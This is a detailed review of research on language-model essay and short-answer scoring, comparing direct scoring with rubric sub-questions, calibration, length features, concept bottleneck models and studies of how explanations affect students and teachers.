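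For direct scoring, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the rubric and ten example answers for each score, or 30 to 40 scored answers per exam question. The other methods in the table learned from 1,000 to 1,500 scored answers per exam question. "Fine-tuned" models are networks that were trained further on those answers.

| Method | Average QWK |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, direct scoring with examples | 0.63 |
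| AnalyticScore, statements checked by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 |
| AnalyticScore, same model after training on o4-mini's labels | 0.71 |
| AnalyticScore, statements checked by GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with the rubric | 0.78 |
| Two human graders | 0.88 |

AnalyticScore with GPT-4.1-mini did better than direct scoring on eight of the ten exam questions, even though GPT-4.1-mini is the smaller model. Its advantage varied by subject. AnalyticScore averaged 0.78 on the science questions, compared with 0.67 for direct scoring, and 0.60 compared with 0.45 on the two literature questions. Both methods averaged 0.68 on the three questions about informational texts. The largest gap, 0.61 compared with 0.34, was on a question that asks for a character trait and the evidence for it. AnalyticScore checked 15 statements for each part of that question.

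Scored examples in the instruction gave GPT-4.1 some idea of the graders' standards, so this comparison is less lopsided than the one in TRATES. But AnalyticScore still learned from at least 25 times as many human scores. Fine-tuned networks that learned from the same scores as AnalyticScore did better than it by 0.03 to 0.06. That is roughly how much performance is lost on these questions by using a method whose scores a person can trace to labelled statements.

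Two other comparisons use the same human scores and vary only the features. When Kim and colleagues replaced the model's labels with measures of how closely an answer's words and phrases match the same statements, a logistic regression reached only 0.56. Training Llama to reproduce o4-mini's labels raised its result from 0.58 to 0.71 with the same kind of regression. Calibration can't explain either difference. A formula fitted to human scores needs accurate labels, and before this training Llama's were so inaccurate that AnalyticScore did worse than direct scoring by GPT-4.1.

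### Small models without any human scores

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,199 ASAP essays using four small open models, without fitting anything to human scores. For direct scoring, the model received a one-sentence description of the writing task and gave one overall score on the official scale. For decomposed scoring, it rated three or four traits from 0 to 10 in separate calls, and the grade came from the average rating. The table shows QWK averaged over the eight writing tasks. For decomposed scoring, it includes results with the average rating mapped directly onto the official scale and with it first stretched to fill the range.

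| Model | One overall score | Trait scores, plain average | Trait scores, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.056 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.162 | 0.336 | 0.353 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.229 | 0.345 | 0.331 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.217 | 0.204 | 0.388 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the whole gain depends on rescaling. The plain average of its trait scores did slightly worse than its overall score, and taking the median or dropping the lowest trait score barely helped. Nguyen and colleagues didn't rescale the overall scores, so it's unknown how much rescaling would have improved them. The other three models gained between 0.09 and 0.17 from a plain average of trait scores, so rescaling can't explain their improvement.

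Rescaling also worked without access to the whole batch. When Nguyen and colleagues took the lowest and highest averages from 30 other essays per writing task, Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.361. However, the results were less consistent from task to task. After correction for multiple comparisons, rescaled trait scores were significantly better than overall scores on six of the eight tasks for Qwen2.5-3B and significantly worse on one. They were significantly better on only two tasks for SmolLM2 and one for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

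There are two other possible explanations for the gains with a plain average. First, the instruction for each trait included a description of it, while the instruction for the overall score listed no criteria. Second, averaging three or four ratings cancels some of the random error in each. Four differently worded requests for an overall score might have produced a similar improvement with the same amount of computation. Scoring by trait took between 3.4 and 6.4 times as long per essay as overall scoring.

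The best result from any model, 0.388, is far below the figures for length alone (0.523) and for the two human graders (0.769). In this experiment, trait questions helped weak graders, but a stronger model may gain less from them.

### Overall scores and trait scores on different essays

Kucia and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result, with five open models agreeing with human graders better when giving one overall score than when scoring traits. The best of them, Llama-3.1-70B, reached an agreement of 0.601 on ASAP 2.0, which has human scores for whole essays. It averaged no more than 0.414 on the three traits in DREsS and 0.321 on the six in ELLIPSE.

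These figures don't contradict the TRATES results. They come from different essays, with different writers, rubrics and scales. ELLIPSE also has an overall score for each essay, so the same models could have been tested on both trait and overall scoring with one set of essays, but Kucia and colleagues used only the trait scores. Their models scored all the traits in one reply, and the researchers didn't combine those scores into a grade. The experiment measured how well a model reproduces human trait scores, not whether several narrow answers predict a grade.

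Calibration also accounts for much of the difference. Llama-3.1-70B scored most ELLIPSE traits far more harshly than the human graders did. The QWK formula given earlier includes the squared difference between the two averages, so the table uses the published averages and spreads to estimate what QWK would be if adding a constant to the model's scores removed that difference. The estimates are for the instruction that gave only the scale and any trait names. They are approximate because the published figures are rounded and pool two subsets of each collection.

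| Human scores | QWK as reported | QWK with the average error removed |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall score | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| DREsS, average of three traits | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| ELLIPSE, average of six traits | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The gap between ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE shrinks from 0.21 to 0.09. Overall scores remain ahead, but most of the apparent difficulty of ELLIPSE comes from severity, which is easy to correct.

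The corrected ELLIPSE figure is well above the 0.39 that TRATES reached from question answers alone, and close to the 0.53 it reached with all its features. The comparison between the methods isn't fair, because Llama-3.1-70B is about ten times the size of Starling and the corrections come from the same essays being scored. But it does suggest how much correcting by a single constant per trait might improve direct scoring.

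### How much of the rubric to give the model

Including a rubric's full text in the prompt is simpler than breaking it into questions, but it has had mixed results. For each dataset, Kucia and colleagues compared a short instruction with one that included the full description of every score level. On ASAP 2.0, the full rubric improved agreement for all five models, by 0.07 to 0.18. On DREsS, it reduced agreement for all five, by 0.02 to 0.05. On ELLIPSE, it lowered agreement for Llama-3.1-70B from 0.321 to 0.235 but made little difference for the others.

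Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another when the model applies them all at once. Asking the model each question separately would avoid this problem. The short instruction in the small-model experiment, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used for overall scores, contained no criteria. Given the improvement on ASAP 2.0, adding criteria might have closed part of the gap with trait scoring.

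But the full rubric may not have made the models better at telling good essays from bad ones. With it, Llama-3.1-70B's average error on ASAP 2.0 shrank from −0.39 to −0.05 points, and its scores spread out more. Yet the published figures imply a correlation with the human scores of about 0.62 with the short instruction and 0.61 with the full rubric. The model appears to have ranked the essays about equally well both times and used the rubric's descriptions mainly to match the graders' scale.

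Another experiment found that a summary of the rubric can work about as well as the full version. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11 with the original 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary, or no rubric. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, the original did better than the summary by less than 0.01, and for GPT-4o-mini there was no significant difference. All three did significantly worse with no rubric.

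Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse with more detailed rubrics because its scores drifted upward, away from the experts'. This again looks like a change in severity. These models date from 2024, and Yoshida warns that newer ones may behave differently. A teacher can't assume that a more explicit rubric will bring a model's scores closer to their own, and would need to check a few essays with each version of the rubric.

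### Evolved yes/no questions outside essay scoring

A system can search for questions that predict the right answer instead of deriving them from a rubric. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) tried this on three classification tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model wrote ten yes/no features and checked each item against them, and a logistic regression learned from labelled examples how to combine the answers. The model then received a report of which classes the regression confused and which features contributed nothing, and rewrote the weak features. It repeated this for up to 15 rounds.

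| Task | Direct classification | First set of features | Evolved features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of news stories (4 classes) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| Emotions in online comments (7 classes) | 38.7% | 34.7% | 41.0% |
| Credit risk of loan applicants (2 classes) | 50.7% | 65.3% | 69.0% |

Evolved features beat direct classification on two of the three tasks, but only the credit result is convincing. Each test used about 100 items and the table averages three random splits, so the 2.3-percentage-point lead on emotions could easily be chance. On news topics, direct classification won by more than eight points. The model needs little more than the category names to classify a story, and reducing the story to ten yes/no answers loses information.

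The credit result is also the clearest case that calibration does not explain. Claude labelled 80% to 84% of the risky applicants as risky, but also 74% to 86% of the safe ones, so its answer carried almost no information and no adjustment could have made it useful. The evolved features succeeded by using numerical limits, such as high revolving debt or fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts. Ordinary software could also have checked these limits, but finding them took labelled examples.

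Essay scoring probably falls between the news and credit tasks. A language model can recognize good writing fairly well, but it has no information about what a particular set of graders rewards. Questions chosen using human scores could capture local standards that aren't explicit in the rubric or the model's general knowledge. But these questions can also capture the graders' biases, and a teacher would have to read them to check for that.

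### Separating the questions from the calibration

A fair test would use the same language model, essays and human scores to fit each formula, and vary only the formula's inputs. One formula would use the model's direct score, and another its answers to the sub-questions. A third would use as many direct scores as there are sub-questions, each from a differently worded request, to check whether narrow questions do more than average out errors. Fitting each formula with and without essay length would show whether the answers improve predictions beyond what word count provides. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for essays as of December 2026.

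One way around the problem is to compare only how scorers rank the essays, since rescaling the scores doesn't affect the ranking if it preserves their order. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, did this for 140 essays, mostly by Asian learners of English, with GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B. They combined the ratings of the 12 most consistent of 80 graders into a reference score for each of ten traits. When they asked a model only for an overall score, its ranking closely matched the human rankings on individual traits, in some cases more closely than when they asked about the trait itself. The study tested whole traits rather than small sub-questions, but it shows that a narrower question doesn't automatically produce a better ranking.

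Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested direct scoring, which is half of this comparison. They gave 18 current open models the official rubric and 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, and asked for one overall score from 1 to 6. The best model, GLM-5.2, reached a QWK of 0.604, and the median was 0.481. They then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate where each grade should begin on a model's scale, and tested the result on the other 900. They repeated this for 40 random splits and selected the best models again each time, so the uncalibrated figure here is slightly lower than GLM-5.2's.

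| Scorer | Average QWK |
|---|---|
| Best single model, uncalibrated | 0.575 |
| Best single model, calibrated | 0.538 |
| Average of the three best models, calibrated | 0.621 |
| Essay length only, calibrated | 0.688 |
| Average of the three best models plus length, calibrated | 0.758 |

Calibrating a single model made it worse. Across all the models, 97% of the scores were 2, 3 or 4, and no choice of boundaries can sensibly divide three values into six grades. Even with 400 human-scored essays, the calibrated model reached only 0.601. Averaging the scores of three models produces values in between, so the boundaries can separate essays more finely.

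This result is evidence against the idea that calibration explains the whole advantage of decomposed scoring, since direct scores didn't improve when calibrated the same way. It also suggests that part of the benefit of sub-questions may come from their finer scale. Fifteen answers on a three-level scale can produce 31 different totals even with equal weights, which gives a formula far more room for adjustment than one whole-number score does. A direct scorer could also get a finer scale, for example by averaging repeated scores or using the model's probabilities for each grade.

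How much calibration helps also depends on what is wrong with the scores. GLM-5.2's average error was only 0.10 points, so there was little harshness to correct. Adding a constant would help a lot more for a model that scores a point too low, as Llama-3.1-70B did on ELLIPSE grammar. Eltanbouly and colleagues don't report the average error of the direct scores in TRATES, so it is unclear which case is closer to theirs.

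The biggest improvement came from adding essay length. In one of the random splits, the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × average model score + 1.39 × natural logarithm of the word count

with grades 2 to 6 beginning at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. If all three models give a 610-word essay a 3, s is about 3.7 and the essay gets a 4. A 240-word essay with the same scores from the models has an s of about 2.4 and gets a 2. So two essays that the models consider equally good can end up two grades apart because of their length. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in decisions that matter to students, and recommend reporting the result for length alone as a check on how much any scorer adds to it.

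Without using any sub-questions, the formula reached 0.758, about the same as the agreement between human graders reported for ASAP 2.0 (0.745). It also worked on writing tasks that were not used to fit it, averaging 0.74, compared with 0.67 for length alone and 0.58 for the best uncalibrated model. The exception was a task about car-free cities, which had the longest essays. Length alone reached only 0.49 on that task, and adding it to the models' scores made the results worse overall.

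In TRATES, most of the rise from Starling's question answers alone (0.405) to the full system (0.595) came from conventional features, including length. Direct scores also improve greatly when they are combined with length and fitted to human scores, so part of that rise might have occurred with a direct score in place of the answers. Eltanbouly and colleagues could test this with little extra work by putting Starling's direct score into the TRATES regression, because they already have both sets of outputs.

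There may be less to gain from either method with the strongest models. Rangel and Davalos also had four of Anthropic's models score 50 of the essays directly. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, close to human agreement, without calibration or a length feature. With so few essays, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85, which overlaps with the results of the best open models on the same essays. The experiment didn't test whether sub-questions would improve on direct scoring by models this strong.

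## What a reader can inspect: weights, corrections and explanations

If a strong model can score essays about as well as people do without sub-questions, the case for decomposed scoring rests largely on what people can see and change. Kim and colleagues considered what test takers, test developers and the schools and officials who use the scores need from an explanation, and derived four principles:

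- **Faithful:** the explanation describes the computation that actually produced the score.
- **Grounded:** the computation starts from features that a person can understand and identify in the student's work.
- **Traceable:** every step from the features to the score is a well-defined piece of reasoning with clear inputs.
- **Interchangeable:** a person can carry out any step in place of the machine and put the result back into the calculation.

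Accurate scorers often fail tests of interpretability. In a 2023 contest to score math answers from a US national assessment, several entries came close to human accuracy, but none met the organizers' interpretability criteria.

### Decomposed scoring against the four principles

When a grade is a plain weighted sum of the language model's rubric answers, the formula faithfully explains how those answers produce the grade, because it is the calculation used. A student who has the answers and the weights can recompute the grade. But the formula doesn't explain how the model arrived at each answer, such as "medium" for transitions.

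How well a scorer meets the second principle depends on its questions. AnalyticScore checks whether a student wrote that pandas eat mostly bamboo, and a reader can look for that statement in the student's answer. The answer to the TRATES question about smooth transitions is understandable, but the model infers it from the whole essay, so a reader can't check it in any single place. Kim and colleagues want features that a reader can find in the text, as with the bamboo statement. Asking the model to quote passages brings questions like the one about transitions closer to that standard.

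A reader can trace a grade from a weighted sum or an ordinal regression, since both add up weights and compare the total with a scale. A grade from the TRATES network is much harder to trace because none of the network's units corresponds to a step a teacher would recognize.

With interchangeability, a teacher can change a label from "low" to "medium" and run the formula again. AnalyticScore does the same to show a student what the score would have been with one different label. Kim and colleagues kept the list of statements short partly because people can't take over a step that involves too many features. TRATES uses 93 questions to score five traits of one essay, and few teachers would check every answer.

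Kim and colleagues warn that a scorer can follow all four principles and still not give people what they need. A formula can be easy to trace even when the features it adds up are irrelevant.

### Explanations that a model writes for its own score

Kim and colleagues reject the easiest way to get an explanation, which is to ask the model for one. They consider such explanations unfaithful because the reasons a model writes need not be the ones that determined the score, and they cite research in which models' written reasoning often failed to reflect how they reached their answers. AnalyticScore does have the model write a short explanation before each label, since this can improve the label, but then discards the explanation.

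A written explanation can also conflict with the grade. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) reports that many secondary-school students questioned their AI scores, especially when positive comments came with low grades, and that teachers often had to step in. A formula can also produce a low grade despite several good answers, but the teacher can then find the weight or constant responsible. Written comments may still help a student revise, but they are weak evidence of why the essay received its grade.

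### Explaining a neural scorer after the fact

Another approach leaves the scorer opaque and studies its behavior from outside. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) studied six DeBERTa networks, relatives of BERT, that scored essays from three writing tasks in grades 6 and 8. Each task had about 12,700 essays and two networks, one scoring expression and the other scoring conventions, such as grammar and mechanics. The networks' QWK with human scores ranged from about 0.78 to 0.89.

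Hemenway and Wolfe described each essay with 61 measurable features, including vocabulary, clause length and word overlap between neighboring sentences. They tried four methods of predicting the network's scores, rather than the human scores, from these features. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the network's scores that each method reproduced.

| Method | R² across the six networks |
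|---|---|
| Six groups of features chosen from theory | 0.33–0.57 |
| Clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
| Factor analysis | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest using the individual features | 0.81–0.95 |

The first three methods are fairly easy to read but often missed much of the network's behavior. The random forest did best, even though it was the only method tested on new essays. But it averages 100 decision trees, each up to ten branches deep, so nobody can read it directly, just as nobody can read the network directly. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore used SHAP, which splits each of the forest's predictions into contributions from the features. The resulting ranking of features describes the network only to the extent that the forest agrees with it.

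The most important feature in all six cases combined word overlap between neighboring sentences with the number of sentences. Expression and conventions shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important features. Hemenway and Wolfe matched features to the rubrics. Features that matched the rubric accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance of the top 15 features for expression, but only 12% to 18% for conventions.

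The low figure for conventions could mean that those networks relied on general writing quality instead of grammar. It could also mean that the features measured grammar badly, since the grammar count covered only certain errors in subject-verb agreement. The matching, which one researcher did by judgement, may also have left out legitimate connections. The study can't distinguish among these explanations.

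If a decomposed scorer included a question about grammar, a reader could see how much weight the answer received. Someone would still have to check whether the answer accurately described the essay's grammar.

### Five features and a weighted sum

Bruno and Becker (2025), in *Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features*, tested how well a very simple formula can do. Their only features are a language model's scores on five elements of narrative writing, so the formula has no separate input for length or readability. The elements come from the eighth-grade standards of the Common Core, a set of American academic standards:

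- establishing the context and characters, with a natural sequence of events
- narrative techniques such as dialogue and pacing
- transitions
- precise and descriptive language
- a conclusion that follows from the story

Claude 3.5 Haiku turned each element into criteria for scores from 0 to 4, which Bruno and Becker checked. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B then scored essays on six writing tasks from state tests. These models were also instructed to give up to three quotations as evidence and to write feedback to the student.

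For each combination of task and model, Bruno and Becker fitted a ridge regression to the final human scores. They allowed no negative weights, so a better score on one element can never lower the grade. They used 3,979 essays for fitting and 1,991 for testing, minus a few that a model failed to score. The table shows the average QWK they reported for each model and its average relative weights (each weight divided by the sum of the five).

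| | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **QWK** | **0.81** | **0.78** | **0.59** |
| Context | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Narrative techniques | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Transitions | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Descriptive language | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Conclusion | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The scorers already in use for these tasks averaged about 0.91, as did pairs of human graders. With the best of the three models, the simple formula scored about 0.10 lower. That gap is larger than the one between AnalyticScore and fine-tuned networks on short answers, though the human graders here had used a different rubric from the one given to the models. The formula's result may be inflated, because Bruno and Becker chose similar numbers of essays at each score where they could, and spreading the scores out tends to raise QWK.

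Gemma's weights stand out because almost half the total goes to descriptive language and only 1% to the conclusion. A writing teacher could question that split without knowing any statistics. Bruno and Becker treat it as a reason to reject the model. A reader could have suspected a problem from the model's low QWK alone, but the weights indicate where to look.

However, the weights don't directly measure what the human graders valued. All three models scored nearly the same essays, and the human scores were the same, so the graders' priorities can't explain why the conclusion got 16% of the weight with GPT-4o mini and 1% with Gemma. More likely, Gemma's conclusion scores added little information to its other four scores. The restriction can also set a weight to zero when it would otherwise be negative. A student told that the conclusion counted for only 1% might wrongly think the graders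 didn't care about it.

Plausible weights don't prove that a model's answers are correct. Bruno and Becker preferred GPT-4o mini and Llama partly because their weights matched the researchers' view of good storytelling, but the researchers had no human scores for the five elements to compare with the models' scores.

In the study, GPT-4o mini produced no usable scores for 35 of the 1,991 test essays, and Gemma produced none for 54, because of content filters or badly formatted output. A school using such a system would need another way to grade essays like these.

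### Reading one grade from the weights

GPT-4o mini's average weights show how such a formula can guide revision. Suppose an essay gets 3 for context, 2 for narrative techniques, 2 for transitions, 3 for descriptive language and 1 for the conclusion.

| Element | Weight | Score | Points contributed | Points still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.24 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Narrative techniques | 0.34 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
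| Transitions | 0.17 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Descriptive language | 0.08 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Conclusion | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The total is 2.14. Raising the conclusion score from 1 to 3 adds 0.32 and brings the total to about 2.5. Raising the narrative techniques score by one level adds 0.34, slightly more than the two-level gain in the conclusion. The conclusion has the lowest score, but narrative techniques have the most points left to gain. Bruno and Becker suggest that feedback software could use the weights this way to choose which comments to show a student.

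This example illustrates the relative weights and doesn't reproduce the fitted model. Each task's formula had its own weights and constant, and those weights needn't add up to 1.

### Correcting an answer and recomputing the grade

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of system a concept bottleneck model. As Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) defined it in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, it has the form

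prediction = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into a set of named concepts, and f computes the prediction from those concepts alone. In Bruno and Becker's scorer, g is the language model that scores the five elements and f is the weighted sum.

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on knee X-rays. Their model first estimated ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and used those estimates to grade arthritis on a four-level scale. Its typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 points, depending on how they trained it, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. They then simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing estimated concepts with recorded human readings. Correcting only two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

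Correcting an answer has a less predictable effect on the score if the formula also uses other information about the essay. TRATES, for example, combines the language model's answers with 85 conventional features, including counts of conjunctions and other word types. If a teacher corrects the answer about transitions, these counts stay the same, even though they may partly measure the same quality.

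Correcting an answer can also make the grade less accurate if the regression formula has adjusted to the model's mistakes. Suppose a model rates everything one level too low, and the formula compensates by averaging two answers and adding 1. An essay that deserves 3 on both questions gets 2 and 2, and the formula correctly gives it a 3. If the teacher changes both answers to 3, the grade rises to 4. Fitting the formula to human answers avoids this problem. Koh and colleagues found that this version did better when they corrected every concept but slightly worse when they corrected none.

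They also found that corrections helped less when f was a plain weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, and couldn't explain why. If the same is true of essays, a teacher's corrections may help less with the formulas that are easiest to read.

*EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to essays. The system predicts scores for eight concepts. Four concern content and structure: thesis clarity, use of evidence, organization and critical thinking. The other four concern language: grammar, vocabulary, fluency and sentence variety. The system computes the grade from these eight scores alone. A teacher who disagrees with the score for evidence can change it, and the system immediately recomputes the grade without processing the essay again.

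Chaudhary and colleagues compared four types of network with and without the concept step. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of essays that received the correct grade. Macro-F1 weights every grade equally, so a scorer can't do well by getting only the common grades right.

| Network | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with concepts | Macro-F1, direct | Macro-F1, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
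| BERT | 80.70% | 81.14% | 60.01% | 62.38% |
| RoBERTa | 80.70% | 79.39% | 61.98% | 58.88% |
| GPT-2 | 78.07% | 79.03% | 57.81% | 56.21% |
| LSTM | 79.39% | 80.19% | 44.25% | 44.21% |

Adding the concept step changed accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points in every case and raised macro-F1 only for BERT. The concept labels used in training came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the system learned to reproduce another model's judgements. Chaudhary and colleagues leave a comparison with teachers' concept scores for future work.

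*REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, simulated a teacher's corrections on ASAP 2.0. Two language models had labelled eight concepts in each essay, and experts had reviewed the labels. Without corrections, the system gave 64% of essays the correct grade. Replacing all eight of its concept predictions with the reviewed labels raised this to about 70%, while replacing them with wrong labels lowered it to about 30%.

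The large drop shows that the grade depends on the concepts. But a gain of six percentage points is small if a teacher has to correct eight judgements per essay to get it. The gain is small partly because REC-CBM pulls every concept score toward an average to reduce the effect of errors, which also weakens correct edits. The simulation also started with the system's most confident predictions. A teacher who started with the doubtful ones might gain more from fewer corrections.

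### What the formula leaves hidden

The formula can't help a teacher notice a wrong answer, which they must do before correcting it, because each answer still comes from an opaque language model. The model may also not judge each question separately. Huang (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined 25 base models and found that their internal representations of different rubric traits shared one dominant component.

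When answers rise and fall together, the weights also become ambiguous. Suppose a model rates transitions and structure from 1 to 3 for 100 essays, and gives both the same rating in 95 of them. Consider two formulas:

- Formula A: 0.8 × transitions + 0.2 × structure
- Formula B: 0.2 × transitions + 0.8 × structure

Formulas A and B give identical grades to the 95 essays, so a few unusual human scores among the other five could determine which formula appears to fit better. Yet the formulas lead to very different advice. For a student with a 1 on both questions, raising the transitions score to 2 adds 0.8 points under Formula A but only 0.2 under Formula B.

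The problem doesn't require answers that match this closely. If both ratings have the same standard deviation s and their correlation is r, then

correlation between the two formulas' grades = (0.32 + 0.68r) / (0.68 + 0.32r)

typical difference between the two formulas' grades = 0.6 × s × √(2(1 − r))

In the short-answer data that Zhao and colleagues used, the labels for coverage of key ideas and depth of understanding correlated at 0.89. At that correlation, the two formulas' grades correlate at 0.96 and typically differ by only 0.28 standard deviations.

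Ridge regression would give nearly equal weights here, close to 0.5 and 0.5, but only because it penalizes large weights. The even split isn't evidence that graders valued both qualities equally. Requiring positive weights doesn't solve the problem either, since both formulas already have them.

Similarly, in Bruno and Becker's results for their fourth writing task, the formula for GPT-4o mini gave context 32% of the weight, while the formula for Llama gave it 1.5%. The two formulas had almost the same QWK, 0.815 and 0.801 respectively. The models' answers differed, so correlation among the five elements may explain only part of the difference in weights. A student could still get opposite advice about the importance of context from two scorers that are about equally accurate.

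Giving a combined weight for closely related questions is safer. In the example above, transitions and structure together have a weight of 1 in both formulas. A developer could also refit the formula on different samples of the graded essays and report how much each weight changes.

### Do explanations help students and teachers?

Studies with students have mostly measured trust. *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems* (Conijn, Kahr and Snijders, 2023) tested a general description of how a scorer worked and a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade had a large influence, especially how far it was from the grade students had expected.

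In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 155 students in an introductory computing course. GPT-4 graded the students' plain-English descriptions of computer code. Students who received information about the grader's accuracy and testing rated its accuracy higher than the control group did (0.90 versus 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2). They weren't significantly more willing to let it grade them on a test, and their own test performance didn't differ significantly. By contrast, *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* reports that explaining the SHAP method increased learners' trust in an essay scorer.

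None of these studies let students inspect answers and weights like those in Bruno and Becker's formula. Greater trust isn't necessarily a benefit, because an explanation that makes a wrong grade more convincing could discourage a student from challenging it.

For teachers, the evidence is more encouraging about feedback than about grading accuracy. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) describes a randomized trial of FeedbackWriter in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The software suggests a judgement and a comment for each rubric item, and the teaching assistant can change either one. According to the university's summary, students revised their essays better with this AI-assisted feedback. The trial tested the whole tool, so the benefit may have come from the suggested comments rather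 than the visible judgements.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), expert graders' average QWK rose from 0.71 to 0.77 when they received a language model's scores and explanations. The automated scorer alone reached 0.73. But the scores alone could have produced the graders' improvement. Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, a vendor's summary of a study, reports that model-written explanations improved educators' feedback but didn't significantly improve their grading accuracy.

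Teachers may also fail to correct a wrong grade even when they can. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which 1,300 teachers reviewed student work with deliberately incorrect scores. They were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh score if it was labeled as coming from AI rather than another teacher. Showing teachers the sub-questions might help them spot such errors, or it might make the grade look more authoritative.

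*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a preregistered experiment, addresses part of this question by randomly assigning teachers to grade with no AI suggestion, with a suggested grade, or with the same grade plus a short rationale. Some suggestions are deliberately wrong, so the researchers can measure whether the rationale helps teachers reject bad advice or makes them accept more of it.

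## Checking the questions and answers against people

A grade can match the human grade even when some of the answers used to calculate it are wrong. Errors in opposite directions cancel when a formula adds up the answers, and a fitted formula can correct for answers that are consistently too harsh.

Human graders can also agree more on total scores than on some individual criteria. Baumartz and colleagues analyzed how two or three graders had judged German students' arguments about using personalized nudges to save energy. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of graders and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.65 for the students' total scores, but only 0.17 for whether the economic argument was coherent and 0.04 for whether the answer reached a clear conclusion.

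A model's answers therefore need to be tested separately, by comparing them with people's answers to the same questions about the same texts. Few essay-scoring studies do this. Bruno and Becker, for example, had no human scores for the five elements in their formula.

### Eight sub-questions about student essays

In *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation*, Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at the education company Pearson, using 225 middle-school essays, five from each of 45 writing tasks. Two of four English experts scored each essay from 0 to 3 on eight narrow aspects of writing. GPT-4o mini then scored the same aspects from a short rubric, with no example essays. The last two columns of the table show how often the model also gave a 0 or a 3 when the human grader did.

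| Sub-question | QWK, two humans | QWK, model and human | Human 0s matched | Human 3s matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0.67 | 0.29 | 9% | 11% |
| Conclusion | 0.68 | 0.33 | 14% | 16% |
| Paragraph organization | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0% | 8% |
| Transitions | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0% | 0% |
| Facts and quotations | 0.58 | 0.49 | 8% | 46% |
| Explanation of main points | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1% | 45% |
| Formal style | 0.46 | 0.33 | 23% | 0% |
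| Subject vocabulary | 0.38 | 0.34 | 10% | 2% |

GPT-4o mini fell furthest behind the human graders on introductions and conclusions, where they agreed with each other most. The graders could easily tell when an essay had no conclusion, and they agreed strongly on giving it a 0. The model gave a 0 to only 14% of those essays, so most students who left out a conclusion would still have received credit for one. When the model did give a 0 for the conclusion, the human grader had nearly always done the same, which suggests that its main error was giving too few zeros.

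Rescaling can't fix this kind of error. If the model gives a 2 both to an essay with no conclusion and to one with a decent conclusion, no formula can use that answer to separate them.

On subject vocabulary, the model came close to human agreement mainly because the humans agreed so little. The graders scored a mix of writing tasks, and their software didn't show the task next to the essay, so it was hard to judge which vocabulary or style was appropriate. The model was also compared with only one human reading, so some of its apparent errors may be the grader's. But the human pairs faced the same difficulty and still reached 0.67 on introductions.

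The human graders sometimes agreed more on the narrower questions than on the overall score for a trait. Their QWK on the overall score for purpose and organization was 0.34, lower than on any of its four sub-questions. For evidence and elaboration, their QWK on the overall score was 0.54, within the range of its sub-questions.

### Steady answers that are often wrong

Andrade-Lotero and colleagues had the model score every essay ten times. Between two runs, its scores differed by an average of 0.13 to 0.28 points, depending on the sub-question. Because scores are whole numbers, the published figures imply that 13% to 26% of the scores changed between runs, nearly always by one point.

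The model gave the same score in two runs at least 74% of the time, but it matched the human grader's score only 37% to 56% of the time. Averaging the ten runs would reduce the variation between them but not the errors they share. A teacher who tested the model by asking it the same question twice would usually get the same answer and might mistake that consistency for accuracy.

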